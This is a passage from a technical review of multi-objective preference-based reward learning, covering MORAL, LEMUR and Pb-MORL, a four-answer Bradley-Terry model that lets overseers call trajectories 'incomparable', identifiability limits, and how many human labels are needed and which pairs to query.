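A reward with the wrong scale does little harm because its weight can compensate, but one that ranks behaviour wrongly is a more serious problem. If a safety reward counts only collisions, for example, increasing its weight won't teach the agent to avoid near misses for their own sake.

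Learned rewards can also fail outside familiar behaviour. Peschl and colleagues found that performance fell when they trained a new agent on rewards learned from demonstrations. They suspected the rewards were specific to the situations visited by the agent that had helped to train them.

Four years later, Adikari and colleagues reran MORAL on simulated robots as a comparison for LEMUR, and the result fits that suspicion. The conditions favoured MORAL, which had demonstrations from agents trained on each overseer's true reward and up to 5,000 comparisons to learn just two weights. They also replaced its original learning algorithm, PPO, with SAC, which reuses past experience. On MO-Cheetah, the switch to SAC improved the results for both overseers throughout training.

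Even so, MORAL's early gains on MO-Hopper didn't last. Adikari and colleagues believe the fixed rewards were the cause. If so, more comparisons couldn't have helped, because they change only how the rewards are weighted.

Adikari and colleagues also report that MORAL's weights collapsed on MO-Cheetah, and attribute this to how it infers the weights rather than to the learning algorithm. The collapse would be correct if all the answers reflected one overseer's wishes, but a failure if they were meant to balance both. Running MORAL with the true rewards, so that it learns only the weights, would show how much of the problem comes from inferring the weights and how much from the learned rewards.

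## Letting people say that two trajectories cannot be compared

Inferring a person's weights from overall choices assumes that the person can choose. Someone comparing a faster clip with a safer one may have no view on which is better. Drago and colleagues argue that discarding such pairs, as Christiano and colleagues did, loses useful information, because a refusal to choose shows where the objectives conflict. They let the overseer answer "incomparable" and learn a vector of rewards from all the answers, without stating any weights or asking about speed and safety separately.

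### The completeness axiom and its critics

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines completeness as the assumption that, for any options A and B, a person finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A. If both are true, the person is indifferent between them. Completeness and transitivity together put all options into one ranking that allows ties, as a single reward function does.

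Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) rebuilt the standard theory of rational choice without assuming that people can compare every pair of options. Aumann doubted that a rational person must have a preference in every case, since some choices are too hypothetical or too complicated for an honest judgement. Drago and colleagues apply the point to training data. An overseer who can't choose isn't making a mistake, and a forced choice records a preference the overseer doesn't have. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same objection to the data developers use to align AI systems with human values, most of which contains only forced choices.

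According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people deny that rationality requires completeness, but most decision theorists think a person should be able to fill in the missing preferences without contradiction. A driver who can't choose between the fast clip and the safe one passes this test if at least one weighting of speed and safety fits all the driver's other choices.

Dropping completeness also gives a reason to learn several rewards instead of one. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that a set of utility functions can represent a person's incomplete preferences if they satisfy the other standard axioms. The person prefers one option to another only when the functions in the set agree. Drago and colleagues use one function per objective, so a clear preference requires one trajectory to Pareto-dominate the other.

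### Incomparable or equally good?

The overseer can answer that the first trajectory is better, that the second is better, that they are equally good, or that they are incomparable. The last two answers are easy to confuse because the overseer doesn't pick a winner in either case.

Philosophers distinguish equally good options from incomparable ones by imagining a small improvement to one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, neither of which seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, but it doesn't seem to. Similarly, when a person can't choose between a fast clip and a slower one, the clips were about equal if making the fast one slightly faster settles the choice, and incomparable if the person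 still can't choose.

*The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the test may reveal only that "better than" is vague. Drago and colleagues make a related distinction. A person may fail to choose because the clip leaves out something important, the question is unclear or the person is being irrational. Or the person may understand both clips and see a real conflict between them. Their model is about real conflicts, so an overseer who answers "incomparable" because the video is blurred would train it on a conflict that doesn't exist. An interface should therefore probably offer "I can't tell" as a separate button.

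Drago and colleagues also cite experiments in which people put off decisions more often when the options conflicted, and chose more consistently when they could put off deciding. Those experiments were about ordinary choices rather than robot behaviour, but they suggest that forcing people to choose adds noise.

### Four scores for four answers

The multi-objective Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Let $\boldsymbol\delta$ be the first trajectory's total on each objective minus the second's, let $d$ be the number of objectives, and let $\bar\delta$ be the average of the $d$ differences. The scores are

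$$h_{\text{first}} = \tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_{\text{second}} = -\tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_{\text{equal}} = \alpha, \qquad h_{\text{incomparable}} = \gamma\sqrt{\sum_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2} + \beta$$

and the probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. The square root measures how unevenly the differences are spread across the objectives. It is zero when the first trajectory is ahead by the same amount on everything, and large when it is far ahead on one objective and far behind on another. The conflict sensitivity $\gamma$ sets how strongly this spread pushes the overseer towards "incomparable". (In this model $\gamma$ is not a discount factor.) The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how readily the overseer answers "equal" and "incomparable" in general.

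This example uses $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0$. If the first clip is ahead by 2 on speed and behind by 2 on safety, the sum is zero and the spread is $\sqrt{8} = 2.83$. The four scores are 0, 0, 0.5 and 2.83, and their exponentials are 1, 1, 1.65 and 16.92. The probability of "incomparable" is therefore 16.92/20.57, or 0.82. The table gives the results for other pairs.

| Difference (speed, safety) | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
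|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| (2, −2) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| (0, 0) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| (2, −1) | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| (2, 0) | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.46 |

The model passes a version of the improvement test. If we start from the equal pair (0, 0) and improve the first clip by 1 on both objectives, "first better" becomes the most likely answer, with probability 0.47. After the same improvement to the conflicting pair (2, −2), "incomparable" is still the most likely answer, at 0.78.

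The table also shows that forcing or discarding answers loses information about conflict between the objectives. The log-odds of "first better" against "second better" are always the sum of the differences, so when the overseer does pick a winner, the model is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model of the total. A designer who kept only those answers could learn only the total. The pairs (0, 0) and (2, −2) would both give even odds, and the designer would need the other two answers to tell that the first involves no conflict and the second a severe one.

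The last row shows a flaw, because the most likely answer is "incomparable" even though the first clip dominates: it is faster and exactly as safe. The cause is that the spread measures how uneven the differences are, whether or not any of them is negative. Drago and colleagues proved that, with two objectives and $\gamma$ below 0.707, a clear preference for a dominating trajectory is always more likely than "incomparable". With $\gamma = 0.5$, for example, the probabilities in the last row become 0.40 for "first better" and 0.30 for "incomparable".

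With three objectives, $\gamma$ also has a lower limit. If the first trajectory is far ahead on two objectives and far behind on the third, it has the higher total, and a low $\gamma$ would let that outweigh the conflict between objectives. The acceptable range is 0.306 to 0.612. With four objectives, both limits are 0.577, which leaves no acceptable value, and with more, the lower limit is above the upper one. A model of four or more objectives must therefore get some clear cases wrong.

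### Why the loss cannot be convex

A loss is convex if its value halfway between any two points is never above the average of its values at those points. Training on a convex loss can't get stuck at a local optimum, a fit that is better than all similar fits but worse than some quite different one. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is convex when the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

When the overseer calls a pair incomparable, the loss with the table's settings is 0.20 if the model predicts a difference of either (2, −2) or (−2, 2), but 1.54 if it predicts their midpoint, (0, 0). The label means that the objectives conflict, but it doesn't specify which trajectory is ahead on which objective, so both opposite predictions fit it well and the midpoint fits it poorly.

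A cleverer formula wouldn't avoid this. Drago and colleagues proved that no model has a convex loss for all four answers if it meets these requirements:

- "First better" becomes the most likely answer when the first trajectory is far ahead on everything, and "second better" in the opposite case.
- "Equal" is the most likely answer when there is no difference.
- "Incomparable" becomes the most likely answer when each trajectory is far ahead on something.

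On the line through (−2, 2) and (2, −2), the loss for "incomparable" can be convex only if that answer has the same probability at every point. The proof then shows that if the losses for the other three answers are also convex, "equal" has zero probability in the middle, where its probability should be highest.

In *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, a master's thesis that preceded the paper, Bianconi tried giving up some of these requirements to get a convex loss. One of the thesis's three models gives "incomparable" a constant score, so that answer is most likely whenever the totals are close, whether or not the objectives conflict. The answer therefore amounts to a tie. When Bianconi fitted this model to simulated answers from the other two, its predicted probabilities were far from the true ones, with average divergences of 0.079 and 0.135, where zero means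 identical. The other two models fitted each other's answers with divergences below 0.01.

Drago and colleagues keep the requirements and calculate what a local optimum could cost. If training does find the best fit, the gap between the predicted and true answer probabilities shrinks with the square root of the number of labels $N$, so halving the bound takes four times as many. If training stops at a local optimum, the bound becomes, up to constants and logarithms,

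$$\gamma^* R\Lambda\, d^{3/2} k\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/p)}{N}} \;+\; \gamma^* R\Lambda\sqrt{dk}\; P(\text{incomparable})$$

Here $k$ is the number of features, $R$ and $\Lambda$ limit the size of the parameters and of the feature differences, $\gamma^*$ is the overseer's true sensitivity, and $p$ is the chance that the bound fails. The second term is proportional to the share of pairs the overseer calls incomparable, and more labels don't reduce it. The guarantee therefore weakens as the overseer calls more pairs incomparable, even though these answers make the approach worthwhile.

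This second term can be very large. In the two-objective version of the paper's grid-world example, it is about 100 times the share of incomparable answers, ignoring constants. By the same measure, a model that gives each of the four answers a 25% chance is never off by more than 1.39, so the bound guarantees nothing in this example unless the constants are tiny or "incomparable" answers are very rare.

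Training may go much better than the bound suggests. Bianconi trained one of the non-convex models ten times on 44,850 labelled pairs, and the final losses were all between 5,201 and 5,205. Practitioners also already accept this risk, because reward models are usually neural networks, whose losses aren't convex in their parameters even with ordinary comparisons. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues show how to find the best fit by solving a series of convex problems, one for each consistent way of deciding which side of each conflict a trajectory is on. If the number of features is fixed, the number of problems grows polynomially with the number of labels. With 25 features, it could still be extremely large.

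### What the answers determine

A model that perfectly fits unlimited answers may still have the wrong rewards, because the four probabilities depend only on the sum and spread of the differences. Any change to the rewards that preserves both leaves the probabilities the same.

With two objectives, the sum of the two differences and the gap between them leave only their order unknown. If the sum is 1 and the gap is 3, the differences must be (2, −1) or (−1, 2). Drago and colleagues proved that, given varied enough comparisons, the same order applies to every pair, so a designer only has to identify which learned reward is speed and which is safety, and could do so by watching a few clips.

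The scale of the conflict also remains unknown. A difference of (2, −1) with a sensitivity of 1 produces the same answers as (3.5, −2.5) with a sensitivity of 0.5, because the sum is the same and the doubled spread cancels the halved sensitivity. The designer therefore has to choose a value for $\gamma$, and it affects what users get:

- **Too high.** If the true value is 0.5 and the designer chooses 1, the learned "speed" reward is really 75% speed and 25% safety. A user who asks for nothing but speed gets the best policy for a speed weight of 0.75. Every policy is still a sensible compromise, but users can't reach the extremes.
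- **Too low.** If the true value is 1 and the designer chooses 0.5, a request for nothing but speed is equivalent to a weight of 1.5 on speed and −0.5 on safety. The agent would then earn reward for being dangerous.

The designer should therefore overestimate the sensitivity rather than underestimate it. With two objectives, an overseer who reliably prefers dominating trajectories has a sensitivity of at most 0.707, so 0.707 would be a safe choice for them.

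With three or more objectives, infinitely many different rewards fit the same answers. Suppose the objectives are speed, safety and comfort, and the first clip is faster by 3 and equal on the rest, so the difference is (3, 0, 0). Replacing each score with two-thirds of the total across objectives minus the original score changes the difference to (−1, 2, 2), which has the same sum and the same spread. The first clip dominated the second under the original rewards, but under the new ones it is slower, safer and more comfortable. The predicted answers to this and every other query stay the same. The replacement rotates the rewards by 180 degrees around the line on which all objectives are equal, and a rotation by any other angle would fit the answers equally well.

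Drago and colleagues illustrate this in a 5-by-5 grid world. In each of ten runs, a scripted overseer compared 5,000 pairs of trajectories, answering according to their own model. With two objectives, reaching a target cell and reaching the top row, the first learned reward was almost exactly right, and the second had the right pattern but was shifted by a constant. When they added a third objective, avoiding cells next to obstacles, part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the other two rewards, and the "top row" reward was positive at the target.

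This experiment is a small illustration of the theorems rather than a test of whether the method works, so the evidence for this approach is mostly mathematical. The learner started with the correct sensitivity and number of objectives, and no person answered the queries. The paper shows the learned rewards, but no agent was trained on them. The theory assumes that each reward is a weighted sum of known features. With 25 features, its condition for varied comparisons requires at least 325 distinct feature differences.

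### Which policies still come with a guarantee

A designer may not need the exact rewards if the resulting policies are good. The policy that maximises the unweighted total is the same under all the rewards that fit the comparisons, however many objectives there are. Drago and colleagues proved that the policies for other weightings are Pareto-optimal under the true rewards if the weights are close enough to equal and the chosen sensitivity is at least the true one.

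The required closeness depends on the number of objectives. The middle column below shows the fraction of the space of possible weightings that lies within the guaranteed region.

| Objectives | Weightings with guaranteed Pareto-optimal policies | Guarantee for the remaining weightings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | all, apart from possible ties at the two extremes | none needed |
| 3 | 60% | approximate |
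| 4 | 30% | none |
| 5 | 13% | none |

For three objectives, the approximate guarantee is weakest when all the weight is on one objective. In that case, another policy could be better on every objective by up to a quarter of the largest range of any objective. For example, if speed had the largest range, from 0 to 40, another policy could be better by up to 10 units on each of speed, safety and comfort.

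The guarantee also doesn't ensure that users get the trade-off they asked for. With three objectives, a user who sets the weights to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) gets a Pareto-optimal policy, but it may be the one that suits somebody who cares most about comfort. The user would have to look at what the policies do and choose among them. A few direct questions, such as "which clip is faster?", should be enough to determine the unknown angle, though Drago and colleagues don't test this.

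Drago and colleagues describe the guarantees as vacuous beyond three objectives. The theorem still covers weightings that are close to equal, but the only policy it always recovers is the best one for the total of the objectives, and a designer could learn that total from ordinary comparisons without a fourth answer. They conjecture that this limit comes from having only four possible answers, and that no other model of those answers would do much better.

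### If people have a hidden weighting

Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, make the opposite assumption about people. They assume that the overseer has an unstated weighting of the objectives and always picks a winner by the Bradley-Terry rule. They aim to recover a vector of rewards from these choices, which would make the extra answers unnecessary.

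The proofs assume the rewards are already known, because they treat learning as logistic regression with the difference between two trajectories' reward vectors as the input and the person's choice as the output. The theorems recover the direction of the weight vector, as in other methods that fit weights to known rewards. If the rewards were unknown and the weighting fixed, the choices would determine only the weighted total of the rewards.

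The experiments have the same limitation. In a simulated thermostat with three temperatures, the scripted overseer's weights were 0.3 on energy and 0.7 on comfort, and the method's average estimate was 0.23 and 0.77. Its error was 0.136, almost the same as the 0.139 for plain logistic regression. Unlike plain regression, it produced several policies, because it samples weightings from a range of estimates. But the overseer had only one weighting, so that range reflects uncertainty about the estimate rather than different trade-offs the overseer would accept.

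People may also differ in their hidden weightings. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an answer but is missing from the data, including who gave it. Its method predicts a range of scores for each option. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* that these ranges aren't enough when an agent passes through several states. Suppose half the people score states X and Y at 1 and state Z at 0, while the other half score X and Y at 0 and Z at 1. Every state then has the same range of scores, but a route through X and Y gives the two groups totals of 2 and 0, while a route through Y and Z gives each group 1.

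Their method, POPL, therefore learns a collection of complete reward functions or policies. It treats every recorded answer as a separate objective, which a candidate either satisfies or fails:

1. Start with many random candidates and put the recorded answers in random order.
2. Keep the candidates that agree with the first answer, then those among them that agree with the second, and so on. Skip any answer that no remaining candidate agrees with.
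3. Save the survivor, reshuffle the answers and repeat until there is a full set.
4. Add small random changes to the set and start again.

When two people's answers conflict, the one that comes first in the shuffle takes priority, so different shuffles favour different people. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues report that POPL served distinct groups better than the methods they compared it with, without using group labels. Their tasks included grid worlds, simulated robots and language models.

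The paper's theorem states that, when answers contain no noise, the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal with respect to the recorded answers. The formal definition of Pareto-optimal needs some repair, because it requires a policy to be the only one that satisfies some answer. No policy qualifies when all possible policies are considered, since a very slightly different policy would satisfy the same answer. Under the usual definition, the claim is reasonable if each group's policy satisfies as many compatible answers as possible.

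Even then, the theorem doesn't let us identify the groups. Suppose one person prefers clip A to B and clip C to D, and another person prefers B to A and D to C. A reward that favours A and C agrees with two of the four answers, and so does one that favours B and D. A reward that favours A and D also agrees with two, and no other reward dominates it, but it matches neither person. With ten contested pairs there are 1,024 such combinations, and only two of them match either person. POPL's collection may include the right rewards, but a further step is needed to pick them out.

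As with pooled labels, more anonymous comparisons wouldn't help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise answers can't identify the hidden types of people in a population, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three options. Suppose half of a population ranks three clips A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, all six possible orders are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but full rankings would show that everyone in the first population puts B in the middle.

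The two accounts of people are similar. Somebody who thinks speed deserves a weight between 0.25 and 0.75, and picks a winner only when the same trajectory wins at every weight in that range, would answer "incomparable" in much the way that Drago and colleagues describe. A hidden weighting is the special case where the range is a single point. An experiment could measure the width of the range by offering people all four answers on pairs with equal totals and increasingly severe conflicts. People with a single weighting should call all of these pairs about equal, while people with a range should answer "incomparable" more often as the conflict grows.

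## How many labels are needed and when to ask for them

MORAL learned usable weights for its fire-and-rescue world from 25 answers, while Pb-MORL collects 3,000 in a single session. Much of the gap arises because MORAL starts with the rewards, while Pb-MORL has to learn them. The number of labels needed also depends on when the overseer answers, which stored behaviour the clips come from and how many questions the overseer answers about each pair.

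### Before training or during it

The simplest schedule is to make every query before training. The reward model must then extrapolate to behaviour the agent learns later, which was a problem for Christiano and colleagues' Pong player.

This problem is worse with several objectives, because the reward model must be accurate for fast, cautious and economical behaviour alike. Adikari and colleagues give this as a reason to collect labels during training. Mu and colleagues add that a model fitted to a small early batch may overfit it, and later sessions supply more labels.

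LEMUR follows only part of this advice. It spreads its queries over training but takes every clip from the exploration stage, so its results are not evidence that fresh clips help. Asking all the queries at the start would produce the same kind of data and give the agent the final reward model from its first training step. Spreading them out does let people stop labeling early if the agent already behaves well.

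Collecting a varied set of clips helped LEMUR on MO-Cheetah. Without its exploration stage, it learned faster at first but ended with lower returns. Pb-MORL draws its clips from behaviour close to the current policy, so its queries change as the agent learns. Neither team tested the other's approach.

### Why old experience needs new rewards

Both methods relabel their stored experience after each session, as *PEBBLE* does. Suppose the model gives tailgating a safety score of 0.4 per step after the first session and −0.6 after the second. If the buffer still held 20,000 steps of tailgating with the old score, the agent would keep learning that tailgating is safe.

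Relabelling takes computing time but no additional labels. In Pb-MORL, one pass covers every weighting because the stored reward vector doesn't depend on the weights.

When Adikari and colleagues turned off relabelling on MO-Cheetah, returns fell only modestly, possibly because all of LEMUR's labels concern the same set of clips, so its reward models may not change much between sessions. Relabelling could matter more when each session shows new behaviour.

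The alternative is to discard old experience and train only on fresh runs. Adikari and colleagues tried this by replacing SAC with PPO, and the agent learned far more slowly over the same number of steps. An agent given the true rewards also learned far more slowly with PPO, which suggests that the slowdown came from discarding experience rather than from poor labels.

### How often to ask, and how much at once

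Large sessions let several people work at the same time. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collect comparisons in batches partly for this reason. But the program chooses the whole batch using the same reward model, so it can't use the first 299 answers to choose the 300th question. Small sessions let the program adapt faster but interrupt people more often. When Adikari and colleagues answered LEMUR's queries themselves, each person answered 25 queries in each of eight sessions, and the agent trained for 60,000 steps between sessions.

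Asking on a fixed timetable also means requesting some labels when the agent may not need them. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) use a program that asks for help only when performance drops by more than a set amount or fails to improve for a set number of steps. It then waits before asking again. They tested it on a simulated robot arm that picks up a cube, with an overseer who supplies the right action instead of comparing clips.

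| When the robot asked | Success rate | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |
| When progress stalled | 100% | 13.2% |
| At random times | 100% | 12.6% |

Random timing did as well as the stall rule, so the experiment supports asking less often but not using the stall rule to decide when. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute the result to the simplicity of the task. The rule would also be harder to apply to reward learning. Their robot can measure progress by its distance from the cube, whereas an agent that learns from comparisons has only the learned reward, which can rise while its behaviour gets worse.

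*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a rule for bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly from a fixed list of options. The agent subtracts a penalty from its reward each time it asks for a label. It asks only when the top two options are close in expected reward, because a label is unlikely to change its choice when one option is clearly ahead. With several objectives, how close the options are depends on the weights. The earlier fast and safe policies, with values (4, 0) and (0, 4), tie at a speed weight of 0.5 but are far apart at 0.9, so a version of this rule for stated weights would ask mostly about weightings near 0.5.

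### What each kind of question costs

Let $S$ be the number of sessions and $P$ the number of pairs each overseer sees per session. The total number of labels is then:

| What the overseer answers | Total labels |
|---|---|
| Each pair under $W$ stated weightings | $S \times P \times W$ |
| Each pair on each of $d$ objectives | $S \times P \times d$ |
| One question per pair, for each of $m$ people | $S \times P \times m$ |
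| One overall choice per pair, from one person | $S \times P$ |
| One four-way answer per pair, from one person | $S \times P$ |

The factors multiply when a designer combines methods. If four people each judge five objectives, every pair costs 20 labels.

The four-way question that Drago and colleagues propose needs one label per pair of clips instead of one per objective, but that label can carry less information than a full set of answers about single objectives. With six objectives and no ties, there are 64 possible combinations of which clip is ahead on which objective. In two of them, one clip is ahead on everything. A perfectly consistent overseer would answer "incomparable" for the other 62, so the designer wouldn't learn which objectives conflict.

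The published settings, with two overseers for LEMUR, are as follows:

| Method and task | Pairs per overseer per session | Questions per pair | Labels per session | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pb-MORL | 300 | 10 | 3,000 | not stated |
| LEMUR, MO-LunarLander | 200 | 1 | 400 | not stated |
| LEMUR, MO-Hopper | 500 | 1 | 1,000 | not stated |
| LEMUR, MO-Cheetah | 300 | 1 | 600 | 7,800 |
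| LEMUR, MO-Cheetah, human overseers | 25 | 1 | 50 | 400 |

The total for MO-Cheetah with scripted overseers comes from LEMUR's default of 3,900 labels per overseer, which implies 13 sessions. Pb-MORL holds a session every 500 iterations, but its total is unknown because Mu and colleagues don't state how many environment steps an iteration contains.

Even one Pb-MORL session uses many labels by the standards of single-objective work. *SENIOR* (2025) reports tests on simulated robot tasks with 150 to 1,000 labels in all of training. Its method succeeded nearly every time at one of these tasks, locking a door, with 250 labels. The comparison is not quite fair, because Pb-MORL has to learn several rewards and work for every weighting of them. But scripted labels take no human effort, so researchers who use them have little reason to limit the number, and their default settings are weak evidence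 of how many labels a method needs.

### How far the budget can shrink

Adikari and colleagues tested LEMUR on MO-Cheetah with 260 to 5,200 labels per overseer. More labels led to faster learning and better results, but 260, one-fifteenth of the default, were enough for what they call adequate policies on both objectives.

This is the best evidence that learning several rewards need not take thousands of labels per person. But it comes from a fairly easy case, with two objectives, mildly opposed overseers and no mistaken answers. The same test on MO-Hopper, which has three objectives and more strongly opposed overseers, would be more informative. Pb-MORL's budget would need a separate test because its reward model has to work for every weighting.

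Segment length also matters. Adikari and colleagues compared segments of 50 steps, 35 steps and a single step, with 300 queries per overseer each time. Learning was faster at first with the shorter segments, but it levelled off after about 200,000 training steps. Performance with the 50-step segments then overtook it and kept improving.

A plausible explanation is that a label on a single step clearly applies to one action, whereas the model has to divide the credit for a label on 50 steps among them. But 300 pairs of single steps show the overseer only 600 steps of behaviour, compared with 30,000 for the longer segments. Adikari and colleagues also suggest that longer segments provide more context. On this task, segment length made more difference than choosing pairs more cleverly. The same number of labels can therefore provide very different amounts of information and require very different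 amounts of work, since longer clips take longer to watch.

### Ten questions about the same pair

Pb-MORL asks ten questions about each pair, and asking fewer is the obvious way to reduce the number of labels. With two objectives and an overseer who never errs, at least half of the ten are unnecessary. Mu and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it follows from the rule their scripted overseer uses.

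If the first clip leads by $d_1$ on speed and $d_2$ on safety, the overseer picks it at a speed weight of $w$ when

$$w\,d_1 + (1-w)\,d_2 = d_2 + w\,(d_1 - d_2) > 0.$$

This expression is linear in $w$, so it can cross zero only once. As the speed weight increases through its ten values, the overseer's answer therefore either stays the same or switches once, at one of the nine gaps between neighbouring weights. Leaving exact ties aside, there are 2 patterns without a switch and 18 with one (nine gaps and two directions), for a total of 20 out of the 1,024 that ten unrelated answers could form.

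A program can find the right pattern by asking at one end and then repeatedly halving the range where the switch could be. Take the earlier clips A and B, with a difference of (2, −1), and speed weights of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95:

| Speed weight in the question | Log-odds of A | Answer | Lowest weight at which A could win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.85 | B | 0.15 to 0.95, or none |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | A | 0.15 to 0.55 |
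| 0.25 | −0.25 | B | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | A | 0.35 |

Four answers determine all ten in this case, and five are always enough. No procedure can guarantee fewer than five, because four answers can distinguish only 16 patterns. A Pb-MORL session would therefore need at most 1,500 labels instead of 3,000, or could cover twice as many pairs with the same 3,000 labels.

The program can instead ask at both ends first. If the answers agree, the eight in between must also agree, so the program can stop after two questions. Pairs with a switch may take six questions. This order is better if one clip often wins under every weighting.

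The saving depends on asking the questions one after another. A program that must fix its questions in advance needs all ten, because two possible patterns can differ at any one of the weightings. People could still work in parallel if the session ran in rounds, with one question about each of the 300 pairs per round.

The argument is weaker if overseers make mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an overseer picks A only 51% of the time at a speed weight of 0.35, which is close to chance, so the search ends with the question whose answer is least reliable. Even if each answer had only a 10% chance of being wrong, all five would be right 59% of the time. Asking all ten questions gives some protection, because a single B in a run of As looks like a mistake.

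More objectives weaken it further. For ten weightings and $d$ objectives, the number of possible patterns is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{9}{k},$$

provided that any $d$ of the weight vectors are linearly independent. Three objectives allow 92 patterns, so no procedure can guarantee to settle them in fewer than seven questions. Six objectives, as in Fruit Tree, allow 764. Nine answers can distinguish only 512 patterns, so the guaranteed saving disappears.

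A designer could also ask one question about each pair, as LEMUR does, and change the weighting from pair to pair. The reward model pools answers across pairs, so it can still separate the objectives. With this design, 3,000 labels would cover 3,000 pairs instead of 300. The segment-length result suggests that seeing more behaviour would help, although the overseer would have ten times as many pairs to watch. Neither Mu and colleagues nor Adikari and colleagues compared the two designs with the same number of labels.

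### Dividing a fixed budget

Two studies from 2026 examine how to divide a fixed budget among different kinds of data. Neither used trajectories or weighted questions, so they offer general principles rather than settings to copy.

Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, consider a researcher who has two AI predictions for every item and wants to estimate a statistic, such as the link between hedging words and politeness. For a price of 1, a person says which prediction is closer to the truth. For a higher price $\rho$, a person supplies the true value, which also reveals which prediction is closer. If $n_{\text{true}}$ items get a true value and $n_{\text{pref}}$ get only a preference, a budget of $B$ requires

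$$\rho\, n_{\text{true}} + n_{\text{pref}} \le B.$$

They proved that some true values are necessary whenever true values contain information that preferences lack. As the share of true values approaches zero, the variance of the estimate grows without limit. They also proved that the best mix includes preferences if the ratio of a true value's price to a preference's price exceeds the ratio of the information they add. For example, if a true value adds five times as much information as a preference, the best mix includes some preferences once a true value costs more than five times as much.

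In simulations and on 5,512 online requests with human politeness scores, the method gave narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on true values. But in the politeness test, the researchers computed the preferences from the human scores, so the test doesn't show how accurately people would make such comparisons.

A designer might divide a budget in the same way between easy questions, such as "which clip is faster?", and harder ones under stated weights. Some of the harder questions would still be needed, because no number of answers about single objectives can determine how much safety a gain in speed is worth. But the price rule of Dong and colleagues assumes that the expensive label also reveals the cheap one, which isn't true here, because an overseer who picks a clip at a speed weight of 0.6 hasn't revealed which clip is faster.

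Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study a different trade-off. Developers of language models often generate $N$ responses to a prompt and pair the best with one of the others. When $N$ is larger, the winner is more clearly better, so the model learns more from each pair. But the data are also less varied. The winner comes from the top tenth of responses 19% of the time when $N=2$ and 81% of the time when $N=16$, so comparisons between two middling responses become rare.

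Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small one when they are plentiful. In a test with an existing reward model as the judge, 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$, though the second option required half as many generated responses. On synthetic data with 131,072 pairs, $N=2$ beat $N=8$ by up to 10%.

The advice about scarce labels depends on what counts as a label. Pukdee and colleagues count finished pairs and leave out the work of finding the best response. Finding the best of 16 responses takes 15 comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one response. The paper says a tournament among $N$ responses needs at most $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but that is the number of rounds, which is four for 16 responses. The 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ therefore require 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the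 8,192 pairs with $N=2$. A large $N$ saves labels only if someone can pick the best of 16 at a glance, which may be possible with images but is unlikely with videos of a robot. With several objectives, the best clip can also change with the weighting, so the overseer might have to repeat the tournament for each weighting.

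## Which pairs to show

Once the number of labels is fixed, the designer has to choose which pairs to show the overseer. A session of 300 queries could use 300 random pairs, or a program could pick from thousands the 300 whose answers should improve the reward model most. Choosing queries this way is called active learning. It adds no work for the overseer, so even a small reduction in the number of labels needed is worthwhile if the calculation takes little compute. Active learning clearly helped in some experiments but hardly at all in others.

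### Random pairs and uncertain pairs

Uniform sampling, the default in LEMUR, gives every candidate pair the same chance of being shown. It needs no extra calculation and covers a wide range of behaviour, but it collects labels for pairs whose answers the model can already predict.

A program can instead pick the pairs on which the model is least certain. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits. A prediction of 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, while predictions of 90% and 98% have entropies of 0.47 and 0.14, so the entropy rule picks the pairs with predictions closest to 50%.

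A reward model may predict 50% because the two clips are about equally good, in which case the overseer's answer is close to a coin toss and teaches the model little. It may also predict 50% because it hasn't seen enough similar clips, in which case the answer teaches it a lot. To tell these cases apart, researchers train several reward models on the same labels from different starting points. If every model in this ensemble predicts 50%, the clips are probably close. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, some must be badly wrong, and a label will help to show which. The disagreement rule picks the pairs on which the ensemble's predictions vary most. Christiano and colleagues chose their queries this way, and *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to an ensemble of weight vectors.

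### Volume removal

To learn a person's weights, MORAL chooses pairs by volume removal, which picks the pair expected to rule out the most candidate weightings. The volume removed is the amount by which the weightings' probabilities fall short of adding up to one after the program updates them by Bayes' rule and before it rescales them.

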